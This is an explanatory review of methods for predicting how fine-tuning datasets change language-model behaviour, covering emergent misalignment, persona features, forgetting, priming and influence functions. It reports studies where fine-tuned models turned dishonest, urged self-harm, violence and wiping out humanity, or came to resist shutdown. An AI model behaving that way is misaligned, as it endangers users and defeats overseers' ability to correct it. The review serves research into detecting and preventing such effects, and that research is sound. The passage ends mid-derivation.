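# Predicting the behavioral side effects of a fine-tuning dataset before training on it

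## What a side effect is and what counts as predicting one

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering a bank's customers. The model mostly learns the job, but it may also start to behave differently on subjects that the dataset never touches. Developers tend to discover these side effects from tests after training, or from users. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Researchers who work on predicting side effects try to identify them from the dataset before the developer trains on it. A developer who expects a dataset to make the model somewhat more flattering can still decide that the dataset is worth using, and is better off knowing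 beforehand than hearing about the flattery from customers.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies prompts together with finished answers, and training makes those answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it lowers the loss

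$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. No term of this sum concerns any other prompt. But the same weights produce every answer the model gives, so a change that makes one answer likelier alters the rest as well, often by amounts too small to notice. The hard part is knowing when the amounts will be large.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The common method, DPO (direct preference optimization), lowers

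$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $p_0$ a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant the developer sets. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. So the model can learn any average difference between the chosen and rejected answers, including differences the people choosing never thought about, such as length.

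Developers often run either kind of training through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 numbers to learn, against 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Learning fewer numbers does not necessarily keep the change in behavior narrow. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without LoRA and found that unsafe advice spread from one subject to others in much the same proportion either way.

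Some forecasting methods use the model's activations, the long vectors of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Texts that share a trait often have activations shifted in a similar direction. A researcher can estimate this direction by averaging the activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that lack it. The result is called a trait direction, or persona vector. Projecting a new activation onto it gives one number for how strongly the text shows the trait. Mukherjee and colleagues built such directions from unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions, then added them to the activations of a model with no unsafe training. At the middle layers this produced many unsafe answers, which is decent evidence that the direction does more than correlate with the trait.

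Unlike a trait direction, a sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to name a trait in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few features out of a very large set. People can often describe a feature after reading the texts that activate it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after fine-tuning on bad data. One feature, labeled a "toxic persona", controlled the resulting misbehavior more strongly than any other.

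### Two cases, and a definition

Jan Betley and colleagues reported that misbehavior in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security holes, and they named it emergent misalignment. When asked about matters unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational framing produced the effect, so the code alone cannot account for it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

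The effect is real but less consistent than its fame suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They report a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's group had selected for interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it under both random seeds, and both of those had more than 200 billion parameters. A forecast about a dataset is therefore always a forecast about a particular model and training recipe as well.

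In the other case, the data is harmless. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it took on the persona of someone from the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues test for this persona with prompts such as a plain question about what year it is.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose an explanation that covers both cases. They suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first, general training, and that later training picks out and refines one of them. On that account, old bird names point to an old-fashioned speaker, and undisclosed security holes point to a malicious one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree, at least about misalignment. When they changed the format of training sets but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into code, the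 rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A wholesale change of character should not depend that much on formatting. The dispute matters to forecasters because it determines whether they should search a dataset for hints about who is speaking or for resemblance to the prompts that users will later send.

A side effect is a change in a model's behavior that the developer did not aim for and that occurs outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. This excludes a model that writes insecure code after training on insecure code, since it is doing what it was trained to do. It also excludes a model trained on bad medical advice that gives bad advice about an illness missing from the data, which is ordinary generalization within the domain. Domingues and colleagues sort test prompts into 15 subject areas and drop those in the same area as the training data, so a request for malware does not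 count against a model trained on insecure code. Their definition of emergent misalignment also requires the unwanted content to lie outside the domain, so it does not cover a coding model that answers a question about dinner with a snippet of code, a habit carried over from its training.

Forgetting, in which a model loses correct answers it gave before, is also unintended and can affect behavior far from the training data. But it is a loss of competence, whereas a side effect, as defined here, is a new tendency. The two are easy to confuse when measuring a model's behavior. A fine-tuned model that says it is safe to push a metal rod into a wall socket may have become malicious, or it may have lost what it knew about electricity. Most studies score answers with an LLM judge, a language model given a written rubric, which has only the text of the answer to tell these cases apart. Domingues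 and colleagues therefore track capability, coherence and refusals alongside the eight misbehaviors they measure. For most of their datasets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers, which shows how much of a change comes from the bad answers and how much from fine-tuning itself.

### What the forecaster may look at

The forecast that takes the least effort uses only the data. A person or a language model reads the examples and predicts what training on them will do. This can work only to the extent that the effect is recognizable from the text. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* studies subliminal learning, in which a model becomes misaligned by training on benign-looking data generated by a harmful model. The effect may not be recognizable from such data. A reader also can't tell from the data which model will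 be trained on them, although Ye and colleagues found that most of the side effects they observed carried over from one model to others.

A forecaster who also has the untrained model can use its activations. Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues recorded a model's activations on a harmful dataset and on 822 test prompts taken from real chats. They averaged the dataset's activations and measured each test prompt's distance from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more "evil" answers to the prompts that had been closer to the average. The rank correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged -0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the untrained model's answers, there was almost no correlation (-0.07).

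That is a strong result, but the set-up helped. Li and colleagues computed the correlation on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, and for the layer that worked best. They also addressed a narrower question than a developer would ask. They started from datasets already known to cause misalignment and predicted *where* it would show, not whether an unfamiliar dataset would cause any.

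A third source of information is the gradient, the small change in the weights that would most quickly make a given training answer more probable. If the gradient of a training example points in the same direction as the gradient of an unwanted answer, a training step on that example should also make the unwanted answer more likely. Calculating gradients requires access to the weights and much more computation per example than reading activations.

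Finally, the forecaster may train a little: on a sample of the data, on a smaller model or for a few steps. Mukherjee and colleagues offer a way to get more out of such a trial. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, varied the training settings, and measured how often the trait appeared in that subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) and in another ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates fell close to a line

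$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out rates near 0 and 100%, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are here the line's intercept and slope. Given the line for two subjects, the rate in the first yields an estimate for the second. But somebody has to train the model to get the first rate, so this is a forecast of spread and no substitute for screening the data.

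A short trial that ends once the model seems to have learned the task can miss misalignment that appears later. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at intervals during training and found that misalignment appeared late. In one run, the large open model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment until after that. In other runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came as late as step 36.

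### One named behavior, or all of them

In practice, answering "Will this dataset make the model more flattering?" takes different tools from answering "What will this dataset do to the model?" Once somebody has named flattery, a researcher can write test prompts and a rubric, measure the model before training, build a trait direction and compare the dataset against it. Naming the trait also makes forecasting easier because it identifies a possibility the forecaster might never have considered. For example, hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether training on a list of birds would change the date a model assumes it is.

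The open question has no list of possible answers, and guesses are hard to check. Most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues built changed more than one behavior, so a forecaster who named a real effect other than the intended one could be marked wrong because nobody had tested for it. Testing for many more behaviors produces false positives. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten of 200 behaviors would appear to shift even if the training had changed nothing. Combining the behaviors into one score hides which ones changed, which is what the developer wanted to know. Domingues and colleagues found fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate but quite different mixtures of deception, dangerous advice and other misaligned behaviors.

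### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be right most of the time without being informative. Suppose that 80 of 100 datasets make a model more flattering. A forecaster who answers "more flattering" every time is right 80 times. A second forecaster reads the data and correctly identifies 64 of the 80 datasets that increase flattery and 14 of the 20 that do not, so is right 78 times. The first forecaster is more accurate overall, but giving the same answer for every dataset doesn't help a developer choose between them. A better measure is the average of the success rates within the two groups, which is 50% for the first forecaster (100% and 0%) and 75% for the second (80% and 70%).

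This happens with real data. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to pick, from a list of eight, a behavior that a given dataset would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random picking would have been right 12.5% of the time if each dataset had only one effect, but because each had several, it would have been right half the time. One behavior on the list, resisting shutdown, was a correct answer for 67% of the datasets, so picking it every time would probably have scored higher than the researchers did.

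"Base rate" can also mean the rate at which the model showed the behavior before fine-tuning. A model that flatters in 40% of its answers after training has changed a lot if it started at 5%, but hardly at all if it started at 38%. Domingues and colleagues therefore score the behavior's change from the starting model relative to how much it could have changed.

When the outcome is a matter of degree, researchers often use a rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$), which compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the results. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated, and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because it ignores size, forecasts that overstate every change tenfold can still score 1. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to know how large a side effect will be.

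Rank correlations also need a comparison with a guess made without seeing the dataset. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models toward one trait at a time and measured the others. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached a correlation of about 0.35, while assuming that every run would resemble fine-tuning on neutral data reached 0.34. That baseline took only three runs per model. Predicting for each trait the average shift it had shown in runs aimed at other traits reached 0.58, though this comparison is a little unfair to Claude because the average requires many finished training runs on the same model.

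The other common measure, $R^2$, does take size into account. It sets the squared errors of a forecast against those of somebody who always predicts the average result:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is a result, $\hat{y}_i$ its forecast and $\bar{y}$ the average of the results. A perfect forecast scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. The score describes a forecast only if the results being predicted were not used to fit the formula. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their lines to all five models together, $R^2$ was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison. When they left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the median was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

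Even the best possible method would not score perfectly, because judging and training are both noisy. Li and colleagues compared their LLM judge with human ratings of 200 answers and found a rank correlation of only 0.60, so a forecast that matches the judge may match human opinion less well. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve open models became significantly misaligned under one random seed but not the other, with the same data and settings, so a yes-or-no forecast for any of those three would have been wrong about one of the two runs.

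## Forecasting what a model will forget and where a new fact will leak

Forgetting is easier to score than flattery or malice because checking whether an answer is still correct doesn't require an LLM judge. This makes it a good test case for how well forecasts can work and how much their success depends on earlier training runs.

### Correcting one answer and losing others

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) studied which earlier correct answers a model gets wrong after its developer fixes one error by fine-tuning it for 30 steps on that question with the right answer. They used three models that are small by today's standards (400 million to 3 billion parameters) and checked 100 examples from each of 36 tasks in the models' earlier training. The models forgot between 1% and 10% of the examples, and what they forgot could seem bizarrely unrelated to the correction. After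 learning the right answer to a question about research methods, FLAN-T5 stopped recognizing two questions about losing weight fast as duplicates.

The model's raw scores for each word, called logits, offer a clue. Before the correction, "duplicates" scored -2.23 on the weight-loss example and "not" scored -2.30, so the model answered "duplicates". The correction lowered these scores by 0.40 and 0.26, which put "not" ahead. On the research-methods question, it lowered the scores for the same two words by 3.78 and 3.38. This did not affect the answer to that question because neither word was plausible, but roughly a tenth of the drop carried over to the weight-loss example, where the two words were nearly tied.

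For a small training step, a standard approximation gives the size of this carry-over:

$$\Delta f(x_j) \approx \Theta(x_j, x_i)\,\Theta(x_i, x_i)^{-1}\,\Delta f(x_i).$$

Here $\Delta f(x_i)$ is the change in logits on the corrected example, $\Delta f(x_j)$ is the change on an old one, and $\Theta$ measures how strongly a training step on one example changes the logits of another. Computing $\Theta$ exactly for a whole language model takes too much compute. Jin and Ren tried two substitutes, one using the model's existing last-layer representations and one using representations they trained for the purpose. Both require $\Delta f(x_i)$, so the developer has to make the correction before forecasting what it will make the model forget.

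A baseline forecaster ignores the correction. It counts how often the model forgot each old example during past corrections and predicts that the model will forget the frequently forgotten ones again. A fourth forecaster doesn't use logits. It turns the correction and the old example into vectors, takes their inner product, adds the old example's record of past forgetting, and outputs a probability that the model will forget the example. Once trained on past corrections, this one can run before the next correction.

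Because forgetting is rare, plain accuracy would reward a forecaster who always predicted "not forgotten". Jin and Ren therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that the model really forgets) with recall (the share of forgotten examples that the forecaster flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

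A forecaster might flag 100 examples, of which the model forgets 50, and fail to flag another 100 that the model also forgets. Its precision is then 50%, its recall is 33% and its F1 is 40 on a scale of 100.

| Forecaster | BART0, last layer only | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5 780M, all weights | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 63.0 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 48.4 | 41.4 |
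| Logit change, existing representations | 69.6 | 43.3 | 19.5 | 12.7 | 17.5 |
| Logit change, trained representations | 73.4 | 57.2 | 36.5 | 40.9 | 31.4 |
| Inner product plus past frequency | 79.3 | 67.2 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Forecasting from logits worked well only on BART0, the smallest model. On FLAN-T5, both versions of this method did worse than counting past failures when training updated more than the last layer. The inner-product forecaster performed best in all five of these settings, but its lead over counting was 11 points when all of BART0 was trained and less than 2 points with the largest model.

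On new tasks, the forecaster relied mostly on information about which old examples are easily forgotten, and what it had learned about the corrections themselves helped little. When Jin and Ren tested it on BART0 with corrections from tasks absent from its training, it scored 50, against 46 for a forecast based only on how often each example had been forgotten before. Without that frequency information, the forecaster's score fell to 35.

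Even so, the forecasts helped reduce forgetting. BART0 lost 9.3% of its earlier correct answers after a sequence of corrections. Mixing random old examples into the training, a technique called replay, reduced this to 5.8%. Replaying the examples that the inner-product forecaster had flagged reduced it to 1.6%, close to the 0.9% that Jin and Ren got by replaying the examples they knew the model would forget.

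### Filling in a table of tasks and examples

Developers usually fine-tune on a whole dataset. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, studied this case using OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version separately on 85 tasks. After each run, they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting each of 141,876 passages from its original training data, using the increase in log perplexity (the average loss per token). This produced a table with one row per task and about 12 million entries.

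They then asked how simple a formula could reproduce the table. The formula writes the forgetting of example $j$ after task $i$ as

$$z_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{jk},$$

where the number of terms, $r$, is the rank. With $r = 1$, each task has one number for how much damage it does and each example has one number for how fragile it is. Forgetting is their product. Here is an invented table of that kind, with one run on a new task just finished and only one passage checked:

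| Fine-tuning task | Forum post | Page of code | Encyclopedia article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summarizing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivia (new) | 0.3 | ? | ? |

Summarizing does twice as much damage as translation on every passage, so one factor explains both rows. On the forum post, the new task did three times as much damage as translation, so its missing entries should be three times translation's, or 0.6 and 1.2.

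Rank 1 cannot describe a task that causes unusually high forgetting on one kind of text. Suppose the summarizing row were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The two complete rows would no longer be proportional, and one known entry would not be enough to determine the new row. If the developer checks two passages and finds 0.5 and 0.4, the only mixture of the old rows that fits is their sum (0.1 + 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.2). The encyclopedia article should then be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Matrix completion does the same with many rows and noisy entries, but it looks for the closest fit because no mixture fits exactly.

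In the real tables for OLMo, one factor explained more than half of the variation and three factors explained at least 69%. For the table of 85 tasks, three factors amount to about 426,000 numbers, far fewer than the full table contains. A few factors probably explain so much because some passages are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next, and some tasks cause forgetting across all kinds of passages. Further factors capture links between particular tasks and passages. One in OLMo-7B picked out pages from the programming site Stack Overflow, but most had no obvious meaning. Harsher training also made the forgetting more uniform. In a smaller table of 19 tasks, increasing the learning rate two and a half times raised the $R^2$ of the three-factor fit from 0.75 to 0.96.

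Three factors fit the newer and more capable models less well. They reached an $R^2$ above 0.88 for the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 0.65 for OLMo2. If that trend continues, the shortcut will work worst on the newer, more capable models that developers prefer to use.

These $R^2$ values measure how well the formula fits tables that are already complete. To test prediction, Jin and Ren held out whole tasks and revealed 30 entries from each new row. They compared matrix completion with a predictor that encodes the texts of the task and the passage as vectors and takes their inner product. Both methods learned from the same complete rows. Matrix completion's typical error was 25% lower than the text-based predictor's on MPT, 4% lower on OLMo-7B and practically the same on OLMo-1B.

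They also predicted which exact answers an instruction-tuned OLMo would lose. Matrix completion scored an F1 of 58.2 and the text-based predictor 55.5, against 6.4 for random guessing. A simpler method, which adds one number for the task and one for the example, scored 55.8, so, as with single corrections, knowing which examples are fragile accounts for nearly all of the skill. On tasks from unfamiliar families, the two predictors tied at about 43.

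The 30 known entries must come from a model that has already been at least partly fine-tuned on the new task. In one variant, Jin and Ren trained for the first 10% of the steps, measured the 30 passages, and used the forecast to choose what to replay during the rest. With the forecast, the developer doesn't have to run the tuned model over the whole original corpus, which can take a lot of compute. But the developer still has to start training to get the forecast, so can't use it to reject a dataset in advance. The text-based predictor needs no fine-tuning on the new task, and in most of these comparisons it was only slightly worse.

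Protecting passages from being forgotten also did little to preserve skills. After fine-tuning on four held-out tasks, the instruction-tuned model's average score on an instruction-following test fell from 39.9 to 21.0. Replaying the passages it was forecast to forget raised the score only to 21.1.

The method also needs the model's original training data, which most companies keep private. Text generated by the model itself might serve as the columns of a forgetting table instead. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that such text could replace the original data in replay with no loss of performance.

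### Why similarity is a poor guide

Jin and Ren found that similarity to the new data hardly predicted what a model would forget. On OLMo-1B, neither shared vocabulary nor similar internal representations correlated with forgetting by more than 0.05 in either direction. Gradient similarity was little better as a predictor, although in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) forgotten questions were concentrated where gradients conflicted most.

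A correlation near zero would also appear if forgetting rose with similarity and then fell again, and there are reasons to expect that. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reported conflicting results in image classifiers. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less after training on two other objects than after training on two animals, so similar tasks looked safer. But when a network first learned two animals and two objects together and was then trained on a task with only objects, it lost more of its ability on the original objects than on the animals, which made similar tasks look more dangerous.

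Their explanation uses a simplified network whose internal features stay fixed after the first task. Each step on a new example $x'$ changes the output for an old example $x$ by an amount proportional to

$$\Theta(x, x') \times \text{error on } x',$$

where $\Theta$ now measures the overlap between the features of the two examples. If the tasks have nothing in common, the overlap is zero and the old output stays put. If they are identical, there is no new error to correct, so training has little to change. Damage requires both overlap and error. As a cartoon, let similarity run from 0 to 1, set the overlap equal to it and set the error to one minus it. The product is then largest at one half. When Ramasesh and colleagues blended old images into the new task in varying proportions, forgetting did peak at intermediate similarity.

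This also resolves the puzzle. Training only on objects never required the network to represent animals differently, so its representations of the two were moderately similar. The network trained on both had learned to distinguish them. Similarity therefore depends on what the model has learned and can't be determined from the two datasets alone.

Later theory supports the peak but adds conditions. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a small network to imitate two fixed networks in turn. They separately varied how similar the fixed networks were in the features they detected and in how they combined those features. With one kind of similarity held constant, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) analyzes linear models and includes a sequence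 of four tasks in which making two of them less alike reduces forgetting. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) found in another analytical model that the peak appears only when the model has far more parameters than it needs. A large language model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples probably meets that condition, but it is much more complex than the model they analyzed, so the result may not carry over.

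*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a less consistent relationship between task similarity and forgetting in systems that learned by trial and error. The most similar tasks caused the most forgetting in some comparisons, but similarity made no difference in another, and the pattern changed with the complexity of the tasks. A developer who knows only that a dataset is "fairly similar" to what the model already does therefore knows very little about the risk.

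### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, replaced similarity between tasks with the distance between two versions of the model. They gave the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$ the same prompts from the new task and measured how far their answers had diverged:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}} \left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

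This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It grows when the fine-tuned model gives low probability to answers that were likely under the original model. Measuring it requires no examples from old tasks, which is useful when a model has thousands of skills it could forget.

They first tested the idea on a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to recognize whether a digit was even or odd, accepting any even digit as an answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Because many sets of answers were equally correct, they could vary how much fine-tuning changed the model without affecting how well it did the new task. A curve based on $D$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on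 the measure, and the change in activations explained 52% to 55%.

They then worked out which correct answers would move the model least and trained it on those, and it forgot less than with any other method they tried. This is better evidence than the correlation because they reduced the distance directly and forgetting fell. For 3-billion-parameter language models trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, the curve explained 71%. Both percentages come from curves fitted to the same runs they describe, not from forecasts of new runs.

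*RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favors the correct ones, tends to keep the model close to the original and causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) saw the same advantage in *Retaining by Doing*. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic game by supervised fine-tuning, its average accuracy on other tasks dropped by 36.4 percentage points. With reinforcement learning, it learned the game better and its average accuracy on the other tasks did not drop.

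But they found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold, and they attribute the reduced forgetting to training on fresh answers from the model as it learns. Supervised training on answers that the original model had written still caused severe forgetting, while generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. This is a problem for judging a dataset by whether its answers sound like the model, because the original model's answers did when training began.

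Either way, $D$ compares the original model with one that is already at least partly tuned. A developer can use it after training in place of a large set of tests, or during training as a sign to stop early, but cannot use it to screen data before training.

### Short trials and guarantees

A trial run offers a compromise. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a system for predicting the results of fine-tuning that includes a simple measure of forgetting, the drop in accuracy on a fixed, unrelated task between the start and end of the trial. A large early drop was a good predictor of trouble in the full run. Short trials may be better at predicting forgetting than emergent misalignment, because Schreiber and Goldstein saw the latter appear late in training.

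*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. It trained small transformers on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that never used some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their output. They could still apply them when a sequence called for it, and lost that ability only after much longer fine-tuning. A short trial would reveal the change in output, but it might reveal little about whether the underlying ability will survive.

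Extrapolating from the start of training can also fail badly. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tracked each protected fact by its margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. During training, they made small changes to the weights in different directions and measured how the margins changed. These measurements predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations from 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered forecasts of forgetting all failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had tested.

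They then settled for an upper limit on the probability of forgetting:

$$U = \exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\left(V + c(a-R)/3\right)}\right).$$

Here $a$ is how far the margin stays above a boundary near zero in a reference run, and $V$ estimates how much it varies between runs. $c$ caps the effect of one step, and $R$ measures how much the model's responses to nudges change as training proceeds. With $a = 0.5$, $V = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$, the limit is about 0.2% if $R = 0.1$, and the fact counts as safe. If $R = 0.4$, the limit is 63%, which is too high to be useful. If $R$ is at least as large as $a$, there is no guarantee.

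This limit held in all 112 conditions tested, whereas a version that ignored $R$ failed in 14. But the guarantee covers only facts that survived the reference run, which is itself a complete run on the new data. A developer can use it to check whether those facts would also survive if the same examples came in a different order. The runs lasted 40 or 80 steps and used plain gradient descent. With Adam, the optimizer most developers use, the measurements became unpredictable after about ten steps.

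### Counting words before training

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that, for a given base model, they could rank new bodies of text by the risk of forgetting without any training, just by counting which tokens each one contains. They traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of missing tokens, which the model uses to compute those tokens' scores. Every training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the others, so training only lowers the score of a token that never occurs in the new text.

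Adam makes this worse because it scales up small but persistent changes. Han and colleagues raised the constant that limits this scaling, for the output layer only, and removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings. Repairing the vectors after training recovered less than 5%, so knowing about the problem beforehand is clearly useful here. The count gives only a ranking, though, and it should be most informative when the new text leaves out much of the vocabulary, as a corpus in another language would.

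### Where a new fact turns up

A new fact can also replace good answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They taught a language model a fanciful passage in which people associate joy with the color vermilion. Afterwards the model also gave vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

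To study this systematically, Sun and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to help produce 1,320 short texts. Each ended in one of 12 keywords, three each for colors, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. The researchers trained on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data, and started afresh for each new text. They repeated the experiment with models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

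They measured priming as

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over test prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}.$$

For "vermilion", the test prompts were unfinished sentences about the colors of other things. A score of 100 means the word became, on average, 100 times as likely to come next.

Of eight properties measurable before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword before training, at the point where it appeared in the text. Less probable keywords caused more priming. Priming was common when the probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that. This threshold comes from inspecting the plots, but it appeared in all three model families.

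The relationship also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword. For those texts, the starting model and test prompts were the same, so the denominator of the ratio was constant and only the context in which the word appeared differed. The relationship among them therefore can't be explained by a rare word such as "vermilion" having more room to rise because it starts from a low probability everywhere.

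The relationship was already clear after three presentations of a text, with one presentation every 20 batches. Priming was much weaker when the test prompts concerned another theme, such as countries or jobs after a text about a color. A keyword's probability predicted how far it would spread much less well when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data. The mechanism is unknown. A natural explanation is that memorizing a surprising word takes a bigger change to the model, which then affects its responses to other prompts. Consistent with this, memorization and priming rose together over the first few steps in PaLM 2, but they did not in Gemma or Llama.

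This check takes a developer little compute. Running the model over the dataset once before fine-tuning would flag the improbable words, which might later surface in wrong answers on related subjects. The check would not have revealed the persona that came from old bird names, because that change did not consist of any one word spreading. The experiments also inserted only one or two texts at a time, whereas a real dataset may contain thousands of surprising words that reinforce or cancel each other.

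Sun and colleagues also used the finding to reduce priming. They took the 48 texts that had caused the most priming and had Gemini rewrite them to make the keyword less surprising. For example, the rewrite of a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion first described them as a bright red-orange and only then named the color. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Some of the drop is probably chance, because the texts were chosen for their high scores, but in PaLM 2 ordinary rewording helped less than these "stepping stones" did. A harder objection to answer is that the score counts only the keyword, so it would miss the model calling sand "red-orange" after training on the rewritten text.

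Sun and colleagues' other remedy edits the weights after training instead of changing the data. They first tried keeping only the largest weight changes, which they had expected to matter most for learning the new text, but priming stayed as strong as before. They then undid the largest 8% of the changes and kept the rest. The median priming score fell by 96%, while PaLM 2 still retained the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as it did without this step. The procedure also worked on Gemma and Llama, but they could not explain why it works.

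## Influence functions: tracing a behavior to single training examples

A developer who expects a dataset to do harm also wants to know which examples to remove. An influence function estimates, for each training example, how much a model's behavior would change if that example counted slightly more in training. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974 for much simpler models, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

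### Deriving the score

Suppose training has brought the weights to $\theta^*$, where the average loss $J$ over the dataset is as low as it can get. The gradient of $J$ is zero there. Now give one example, $z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights shift by some small amount $\Delta$, and at the new minimum the gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta^* + \Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta^* + \Delta) = 0.$$

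Because $\Delta$ is small, the first term is close to $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The second term is close to $\epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Let $f$ be a number that measures the behavior, such as the model's loss on an unwanted answer. The shift changes $f$ by about $\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top \Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ leaves the influence score:

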